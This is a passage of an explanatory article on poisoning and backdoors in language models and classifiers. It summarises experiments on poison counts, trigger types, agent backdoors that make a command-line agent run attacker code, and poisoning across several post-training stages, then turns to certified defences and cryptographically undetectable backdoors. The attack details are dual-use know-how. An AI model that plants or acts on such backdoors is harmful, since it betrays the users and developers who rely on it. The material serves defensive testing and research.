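Readers will often disagree about what share of phones an attacker could compromise, so it helps to report results for several. Someone who thinks 0.01% is too low can then look up the damage at 0.1% or 1%. It also helps to report how each defence performs against both the standard attack and one designed to evade it, because the gap between the two results shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

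## Experiments on language models

Retraining a frontier model, one of the most capable language models of its day, for every poisoning test would take far too much computing power. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with only 4 billion parameters for 4.5 days on 16 H200 graphics processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours. The later stages, which turned the model into an agent, took about 100 processor-hours.

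Pretraining computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of text. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would need about 10,000 times as much computation. One such run would take 72 days on 10,000 H200s. A test with three poison budgets and a clean baseline, each repeated with three seeds, would need twelve runs and take more than two years on the same hardware.

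Researchers simulate poisoning by pretraining models much smaller than frontier models, resuming the training of an existing model from a saved checkpoint, or poisoning only the post-training data. How well the results apply to a frontier model depends on how they change with model size, the amount of clean data and the later stages of training.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

Developers measure pretraining text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In earlier studies of pretraining poisoning, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the tokens, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the next experiment. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, they would become harder as corpora grew.

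Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes (600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number.

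The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random text. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

They measured success by comparing the perplexity of text the model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard each token is to predict, so it is much higher for gibberish. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

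The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model but only 0.00016% for the 13B model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training for every model size, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through training, a 13B model had read far more clean text than a 600M model, but both had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. Manoj and Blum's proof predicts this pattern.

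Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, instead of pretraining more models. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and runs with different rates reached similar attack success rates (ASR) after the same number of poisoned samples.

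The number did depend on how the researchers distributed the poison. A model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, and when more of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison to learn the behaviour. A tester who packs all the poison into a few batches could therefore overestimate how much is needed by a real attacker, whose documents would probably be scattered through the corpus.

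They also started from three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each on batches that contained only poison. With the same learning rate, all three had a high attack success rate after four batches. The amount of earlier training on clean text made no clear difference.

On standard benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also set off the backdoor, but further training on clean data quickly reduced these false activations. An attacker who places poison early in training could therefore leave a backdoor that people are less likely to discover by accident.

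### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version had started with an ASR of almost 100%. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A single measurement soon after the poison stops therefore does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

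Post-training was much more effective. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and ASR fell almost to zero. They also planted the same backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Training that model on 100 German questions with English answers brought ASR below 30%.

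This stand-in may have been unusually effective, because it directly trained the model not to answer in German. Safety training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the comparison is reasonable for a backdoor that gets around refusals, but less convincing for a behaviour the developer never thought to train against. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

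Earlier studies had found mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into an already pretrained model from Anthropic's Claude family. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. In another 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining data. Backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived later training, but most of those meant to make it obey harmful requests did not.

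Hu and colleagues tested persistence through a complete training process. They pretrained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out a user's request by issuing commands to a computer. This post-training had three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 example answers, half of the main set being command-line tasks.
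2. Preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, to make the model safer.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, with an automatic check of each answer.

The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run code on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was ordinary text, a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without any action by the attacker. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

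The next table gives ASR after all three stages. Each cell shows the average of three seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Trigger and model size | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text, 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary text, 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Ordinary text, 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
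| Rare string, 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare string, 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

Post-training did not remove the backdoor, and the first stage made it easier to detect. With the ordinary trigger, the 4B model's success rate over 32 attempts was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training. Hu and colleagues explain that a newly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which the agent receives requests. Testing at that point could therefore make a strong backdoor look weak.

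The form of the poison strongly affected the results. Those in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour. With these documents, the 4B model's success rate over 32 attempts was 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. Had they tried only these, they would probably have concluded that clean post-training removes this kind of backdoor.

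Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on pretraining benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models never issued it, with or without a trigger.

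The controls are less complete for the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues tested it on setup requests, where downloading something is often a natural step. For the rare string, they used unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the difference between the two triggers may come from the tasks. Hu and colleagues also don't report a control with the same setup requests and a different company's name in the path, so it isn't clear how closely a path must match the trigger to set off the backdoor.

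### One attempt or many

For the 4B model, the ordinary trigger worked in 50.9% of single attempts, but it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests. Hu and colleagues use the second figure as their main result because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, a tester could calculate the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts:

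1 − (1 − p)^32

For one 4B model with the rare-string trigger, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on 73% of requests. The measured figure was 20.0%, because the successes were concentrated on certain requests.

A tester therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly. The figure of 92.7% comes from asking the same question 32 times, so it doesn't give the chance that an agent misbehaves at least once over 32 different tasks. That chance could be higher, because the backdoor might work on a new task even if it fails on an earlier one.

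The single-attempt figure is more useful for estimating how often the backdoor would activate across many users. At a rate of 1.8%, an agent that encountered the rare string in 1,000 separate requests like those in the test would issue the attacker's command about 18 times. Even that low rate is a serious failure for an agent with access to important machines.

### Model size and the amount of clean data

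Souly and colleagues found that poisoning was about as successful at every model size they tested, while Hu and colleagues found that it was more successful on larger models. The two experiments varied different factors.

| | Souly and colleagues, gibberish backdoor | Hu and colleagues, main experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model sizes | 600M to 13B | 0.6B to 4B |
| Training text | grows with model size | 100 billion tokens at every size |
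| Number of poisoned documents | same at every size | same at every size |
| Poisoning rate | falls as models grow | 0.1% at every size |
| Time of measurement | during and after pretraining | after each stage, including post-training |
| Effect of size | little difference | success rises with size |

The second experiment used the same corpus for every model, so the increase in success is evidence that larger models retained or used the poison better. In the first experiment, larger models were also trained on more clean text, which diluted the poison. If larger models learn better from a few examples, this could have offset the dilution and made the success rates look the same at every size.

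Some runs used half or double the usual amount of clean text without changing the model, which helps separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. The attack still worked with 250 poisoned documents. However, because that number was enough for the gibberish backdoor to work in every case, the experiment couldn't show much about whether larger models were more vulnerable. A number between 100 and 250, at which the attack worked on some models but not others, might have shown a difference.

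Because every model size was trained on the same corpus, the 0.6B model read about 167 tokens per parameter and the 4B model 25. The experiment doesn't show whether this difference affected how well the backdoor survived. The two teams share two members, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, so the studies are not fully independent.

According to Souly and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues concluded in 2024, before either study, that larger models are more vulnerable. But individual results in Hu's experiment varied a lot around the averages. With the ordinary trigger, the best result for a 1.7B model over 32 attempts was 83.5%, not far below the worst result for a 4B model, 87.9%.

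Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, with a single seed each. In these runs the clean text grew with model size, from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. The 4B model's rate was higher, at 1.4%, with only 2,500 documents. These differences probably reflect the choice of seed more than model size or poison count.

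The agent backdoor failed completely in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the number that always worked for the gibberish backdoor. Possible reasons are that producing gibberish is simpler than issuing one exact command, that the agent backdoor also had to survive post-training, and that its documents were shorter. The poisoning rates reported by the two teams imply that 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment but about 50,000 in the agent experiment. A tester should therefore report the length of the poisoned documents as well as their number.

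### Poison in post-training data

Post-training needs much less computing power than pretraining, so researchers can test more models and more kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. They increased the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When the trigger was absent, the models mostly continued to refuse harmful requests.

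They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, 50 to 90 poisoned ones were enough to make the language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time. They fitted a formula to these results, with n training examples in total and β poisoned ones:

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, if the training data grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same ASR. This is why Souly and colleagues call the number "near-constant". But the formula doesn't reliably predict the number itself. It predicts that 32 to 37 poisoned examples would give an ASR of 80%, fewer than the experiments needed, and the researchers warn that many other formulas could fit similar data.

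The number of poisoned examples the attack needed depended much more on training settings than on the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at the highest rate, which was 16 times the lowest. The order of the data also mattered. Llama's backdoor almost disappeared when 100,000 clean examples followed the poisoned ones. When the learning rate fell steadily towards zero during training, poisoned examples at the end had little effect. A count measured with one set of training settings may therefore be wrong for another.

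*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a special trigger phrase. The poison makes a model insert a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a poem. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2B to 32B parameters, on 1,000 benign examples and 10 poisoned ones.

The experiments covered 16 versions of the attack on each model. In the main poetry test, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and versions. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The planted content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

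An attacker who can test the poison on a similar model might find a version that does nearly as well as the maximum, while one who has to guess would do about as well as the average. The tester should try many versions, because testing only one could make the same model look either fairly safe or very vulnerable.

Sun and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect on attack success rate (ASR). The average ASR was 41.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, 25.9% for Mistral-7B, 52.2% for Qwen-2-14B and 47.6% for Qwen-2-32B. The wording of the poison mattered more. Mentioning the planted item five times in each poisoned example, rather than once, roughly doubled ASR. Asking for longer answers reduced ASR, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000 words.

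The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers trained for up to six passes through the data so that the poison could take full effect. The benign examples came from 20 other tasks, so the training data contained no clean examples of the task under attack. A developer whose data includes hundreds of clean poems might see a weaker effect from ten poisoned ones. One simple change, training the model to predict the instructions as well as the answers, substantially reduced ASR.

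**Poison at more than one stage.** Testing each post-training dataset separately can mislead a developer, who may find that poison in any one of them does little harm, as Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those (2%) planted a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present.

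They then applied one of two kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains it to get higher scores from a separate reward model, which is itself trained on similar pairs. With clean preference data, both methods reduced the backdoor's ASR to nearly zero.

The backdoor came back when the preference data also contained poison. The table gives results for DPO on the 1.7B Qwen model.

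| Poisoned share of refusal examples | Poisoned share of preference pairs | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The second and third rows don't contain the same number of poisoned examples, because their percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless compare them as two ways of allocating a total of 1.5% poisoned data. Poisoning the preference data alone was also nearly enough for the attack to succeed.

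The PPO results are better evidence that clean preference training can leave a backdoor dormant. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself. Combined with poisoned fine-tuning data, it restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the 1.7B model. When the researchers ran a round of clean DPO before PPO, the poisoned reward model no longer restored the backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

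These results look very different from those of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor survived clean preference training almost unchanged. In the Sanderson study, preference training taught the model to avoid harmful answers, the behaviour the backdoor was meant to produce. In Hu's experiment, safety training on harmful conversations did little to correct what the model had learned about a command. The two studies also planted their backdoors at different stages, so the type of behaviour may not be the only cause of the difference. A tester can't assume that clean post-training will either remove a backdoor or leave it in place, and has to measure the specific behaviour after the final stage.

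### How poison affects ordinary performance

Backdoors can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged, but larger amounts of poisoned data can also make a language model worse in general. In the earlier example of a model that is just an average, 5% poison shifted the average by 0.5 and 10% shifted it by 1.0. If the loss is the average squared distance from the clean numbers, these shifts raise it by 0.25 and 1.0, so doubling the poison quadruples the increase in loss.

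*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that this square law holds much more widely. If training has reached the bottom of a smooth loss curve, a small share of poison, ε, shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The curve is flat at the bottom, so the loss on clean data rises in proportion to the square of the shift, or ε².

Their experiments on language models didn't follow this law. They pretrained pairs of models with the same design and the same amount of text, one clean and one poisoned, and compared their perplexity on clean text:

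poisoned perplexity / clean perplexity − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, so some assumption behind the square law must fail in real training. Halder and colleagues propose that the cause is rare, extreme examples in the clean data. Suppose a model limits the influence of any example to a cutoff τ. A higher cutoff keeps more of the useful information in the extreme clean examples but lets each poisoned example do more damage. In their simplest case:

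- the error from cutting off clean examples is proportional to τ^−(q−1), where a larger q means that extreme examples are rarer
- the error from poison is proportional to ε × τ
- the two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q)
- both are then proportional to ε^(1−1/q), and squaring this gives a loss proportional to ε^(2−2/q)

With q = 4, the exponent is 1.5 when there is far more data than the model has dimensions. When the amount of data and the number of dimensions grow in proportion, the theory gives an exponent of q/(q+2), or about 0.67 for the same q.

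The exponent matters when a tester uses the damage measured at a high poisoning rate to estimate the damage at a lower one. If the rate falls 100-fold, the damage falls 10,000-fold under the square law, 1,000-fold with an exponent of 1.5, and only about 22-fold with an exponent of 0.67. A tester who assumed the square law could greatly underestimate the damage from a small amount of poison.

The mathematics is exact for the simplified model, and simulations matched it. Applying it to language models relies on the hypothesis that stopping training after a limited time has the same effect as the cutoff. In the experiments, the exponent changed during training and increased with model size, so a curve fitted to a small model may not hold for a large one.

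This theory can't predict whether a backdoor will work. Halder and colleagues measured only performance on clean text and used more poisoned data than most backdoor studies. In Hu's experiment, the poisoned 4B agent performed about as well as a clean one on ordinary tasks, but it often carried out the backdoor behavior when the trigger was present.

### Applying the results to frontier models

For a frontier developer, the most useful result is that more clean data gives little protection against a backdoor. Experiments showed this for two behaviours in pretraining and for several fine-tuning datasets, and there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Developers should therefore set the amount of poison in their tests as a number of documents, and not assume that a larger corpus will make an attacker's poison harmless.

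The number 250 is much less certain. The largest model in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would be about 0.000004% of the text. Assuming they would still work extends the result to nearly 40 times as much data as anyone tested. The agent experiments also show that a different behaviour can need far more than 250 documents.

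The success rates also can't be reliably extrapolated beyond these experiments. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B model, because success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. Their warning is reasonable, but it rests on three small models. Many developers now train on higher-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how this affects the poison. The experiments also planted fairly simple behaviours, so they don't show whether an attacker could use pretraining data to make a coding agent insert different, subtle flaws into each program it works on.

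Tests on small models can miss a serious problem. With the same corpus, the same poison and the ordinary trigger, the 0.6B agent obeyed in 0.7% of single attempts and the 4B agent in 50.9%. A developer who tested only the smallest model might have dismissed the attack. It is safer to test several sizes, with several seeds at each, and look at the trend.

A frontier developer can also test a poisoned copy of the real model by taking a checkpoint from late in pretraining, training the copy briefly on a mixture of clean and poisoned text, and then putting it through full post-training. This avoids repeating most of pretraining, and the Pythia results suggest that a late checkpoint needs about as much poison as an early one. The main weakness is that the test could overstate how well poison from early in the corpus would survive, because little clean pretraining follows the poison to weaken the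 backdoor.

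## What can be proved about poisoning

A simulated attack gives only a lower bound on the damage that poisoning can do, whereas a certificate limits the damage from any attack within a stated budget, provided that its assumptions hold.

In the earlier example of a model that averages 100 numbers, a tester who set all five poison points to 4 would measure a shift of 0.2, so the worst possible shift is at least 0.2. It is at most 0.5, because five numbers no larger than 10 can't add up to more than 50. The measured shift reaches that upper bound only if the tester sets all five points to 10.

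### A bound for filtered data

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated both bounds for a developer who deletes outliers and then trains an SVM on the rest. The attacker can add poison equal to a share ε of the clean data, but only examples that pass the filter have any effect. For any model w, let

U(w) = average loss on the clean data + ε × highest loss of any example that passes the filter

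Whatever poison the attacker adds, the total loss of model w can't exceed U(w). Training minimizes total loss, so the developer's model does at least as well as w. Every choice of w therefore gives an upper bound on that model's loss, and the researchers searched for the lowest one. Their search alternates between finding the worst allowed example for the current model and adjusting the model to fit it. The examples it finds also form an attack, which gives the lower bound.

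"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first assumes a filter that knows the true average of each class. It proves that poison equal to 30% of the clean data cannot raise the error rate above 7% for telling the digit 1 from 7, or above 10% for telling dogs from fish. The worst attack in the paper reached 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The 23% is only a lower bound on the error an attacker could cause, and Koh and colleagues' later attack did more damage with the same amount of poison, though against a different set of filters.

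A real developer has to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison. With 5% poison or less, the digit classifier was still safe. With 30%, the attack shifted the averages, got past the filter and raised the error from 1% to 40%. The 7% bound was still correct, but it applied only to a filter that the poison couldn't influence.

The bound is also approximate, because it assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data and that the filter doesn't delete clean examples that matter. It requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. It limits only average damage, so an attacker could still get one chosen email through. Because the calculation needs clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

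### Smoothing over the labels

Other certificates cover one prediction at a time. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) proves that a given prediction would stay the same if an attacker flipped up to r training labels.

Imagine training a huge number of classifiers, each on a copy of the data in which every label flips with probability q, and letting them vote. The random flips partly drown out the attacker's, so a few more flipped labels hardly change the mix of copies, and a large majority can't disappear. With two classes, if a share p of the classifiers votes for the winning answer, that answer is safe as long as

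r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × ln(q/(1 − q)))

For a majority of p = 0.99, the bound certifies the prediction against 19 label flips when the noise level q is 0.4, but against none when q is 0.1. More noise therefore raises the number of certified flips for a given majority, but it also makes the majority smaller and the classifier less accurate. A tighter version of the bound certifies about twice as many flips.

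Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by using a linear model fitted by least squares, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them bound p by calculation instead of simulation. The linear model works on features from a neural network or another method that did not use the labels in question.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and the certificate covers. On the dog and fish photographs, with 1,800 training images, a simple attack needed at most 23 flips to change the prediction for more than 99% of test images. With smoothing, certified accuracy against 23 flips was 81.3%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. The defence also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, from 99.1% to 94.5% on the digits 1 and 7.

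### Splitting the data and taking a vote

An attacker who can add whole examples needs a different defence. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed one that works with neural networks and makes no assumption about what the poison looks like:

1. Split the training data into k separate parts, using a rule that looks only at the example itself. For images, the rule can be the sum of the pixel values.
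2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one part of the training set, so it changes at most one model and one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that model.

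Suppose 250 models vote, with 160 for "spam", 60 for "legitimate" and 30 for a third category. Each change can move one vote from "spam" to "legitimate", which narrows the gap of 100 by two. After 49 changes, the vote is at worst 111 to 109 and the answer is still "spam". After 50 it could be 110 to 110. The prediction therefore withstands 49 changes, or 50 if ties go to the leading class. In general, the number is

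(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the leader wins ties and 1 otherwise. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the edited version may land in another part.

The guarantee also applies to poison already in the collected data, which makes it useful for a finished model. If up to 49 poisoned examples were added, removing them would take at most 49 changes, so the answer would have been the same without them. The developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned, but does need a reason to believe that there are no more than 49. The answer could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

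The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The fourth column shows the number of added or removed examples at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy | Average accuracy of one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 56.39% |
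| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 23.20% |

With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on only about 1,000 images. The vote is 70% accurate, while Lu and colleagues measured 95% for a ResNet-18 trained on the whole dataset, though part of that gap may come from the different network. Using more parts raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but also makes each model worse. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate.

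Nine images is also few compared with the roughly 75 that Turner and colleagues used to plant backdoors in ordinary CIFAR-10 models. The certificate can't rule out that 75 images would defeat the vote, but it doesn't show that they would.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the images and take only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version had 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50% certified accuracy against 392 flips. The FLIP attack used 1,000 flips, so even this certificate doesn't rule it out.

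The vote can also protect against backdoors, since an image with a trigger is just another input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. A trigger such as a tennis ball can fool even an unpoisoned classifier, and the certificate might then only guarantee the wrong answer.

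*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) shows how to get larger certificates by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an unproven conjecture which implies that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the underlying models learn from as little data as possible. If the conjecture is true, further progress would have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples, rather than from cleverer voting.

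### Limiting when the poison arrived

A certificate that assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples is of little use if the attacker can open a thousand accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead assume limits on the attack's timing. Their certificates hold for any number of poisoned examples, provided that the attack began recently enough or was short enough.

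The developer trains one new model per period, such as a month, on recent data, and the latest k models vote. Suppose 24 models each learned from a single month of data, and they vote 16 to 6. An attack that began in the last three months can affect only three models, so the worst result is 13 to 9, even if the attacker added a million examples. If each model instead learned from three months of data, a one-month attack could affect three models.

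The main assumption is that attackers can't backdate their data, though they can still delay clean data by blocking it and submitting it again later. A developer who doesn't trust the dates on web pages can use the date they first collected each page. The method suits data that changes slowly. Wang and Feizi built their benchmark from news headlines in 41 categories over 71 months. Most categories appeared in only some of those months, so older models would vote on categories missing from their training data.

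### Certificates for generated text

Voting is harder to apply to language models because changing one token can change everything that follows. Requiring the output to stay identical is also often too strict, since a harmless rewording would count as a failure.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the model doesn't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for "save", 38 for "send" and 2 for "delete". An attacker can change the output by moving 12 votes from "save" to "send". Getting "delete" takes 32 changed votes, because it needs more votes than each of the other two (34 against 33 and 33). If "delete" is the only dangerous answer, the relevant threshold is 32.

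One voting method certified an agent's tool calls (its commands to other software) against changes to up to 0.5% of the training dataset. With preference training, the method could guarantee stability over eight tokens. It also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

Splitting the data adds little training compute, but every model has to run for every token. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The certificates cover only post-training data, so if all the models start from the same pretrained model, poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote.

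Two other recent approaches don't depend on voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard training without modifying it. Its certificates are "complete", meaning that if the method can't certify a prediction, an attack within the budget exists, so the lower and upper bounds meet. But mixed-integer programs can take exponentially long to solve, so the method is probably practical only for small models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses one framework for poisoning, privacy and the removal of chosen data from a model, and suggests combining this framework with voting.

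### Backdoors that no examiner can find

All of these certificates assume that the developer trains the model honestly, but a company that buys a finished model may have no assurance of that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of their application so that the bank approves it. The paper proves that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor, and gives two constructions for different kinds of access to the model.

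The first works on any classifier and defeats an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The firm adds a signature check to the classifier:

1. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature.
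2. If the signature is invalid, the classifier answers normally.
3. If it is valid, the check changes the answer.

The examiner would have to forge a signature to find even one input that sets off the backdoor. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help the examiner make a new one. The firm can also build the network so that further training by gradient descent doesn't change it at all. But an examiner who can read the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

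The second construction hides the backdoor from an examiner who has the weights and the training data. It works on a simple kind of network in which the first layer applies randomly chosen weights and cosine functions to the input, and only the final layer is trained. The firm uses the correct data and training algorithm but cheats by drawing the random weights from a distribution with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of all the random layer's outputs, which reverses the answer.

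Telling these weights from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on these problems being hard to protect data against future quantum computers. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key. The construction covers networks with one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor could survive further training.

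These results are mainly about a malicious trainer. They don't show that an attacker who can only add data, such as pages in a web corpus, could plant an undetectable backdoor, because both constructions require control over the model or its random numbers. The paper says that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable with statistical methods such as spectral signatures. That argument is weaker than the proofs, since spectral signatures missed most of Saha and colleagues' hidden triggers.

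Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the results to networks that the seller has scrambled to protect trade secrets, and introduced a version for language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies undetectability that doesn't depend on limits to the examiner's computing power.

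A clean audit can't prove in general that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. The buyer could instead require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm, but would also have to supply or verify the random numbers it uses. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also helps only if the buyer already knows which algorithm to use, and many buyers are paying the supplier for that expertise.

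### Removing a backdoor without finding it

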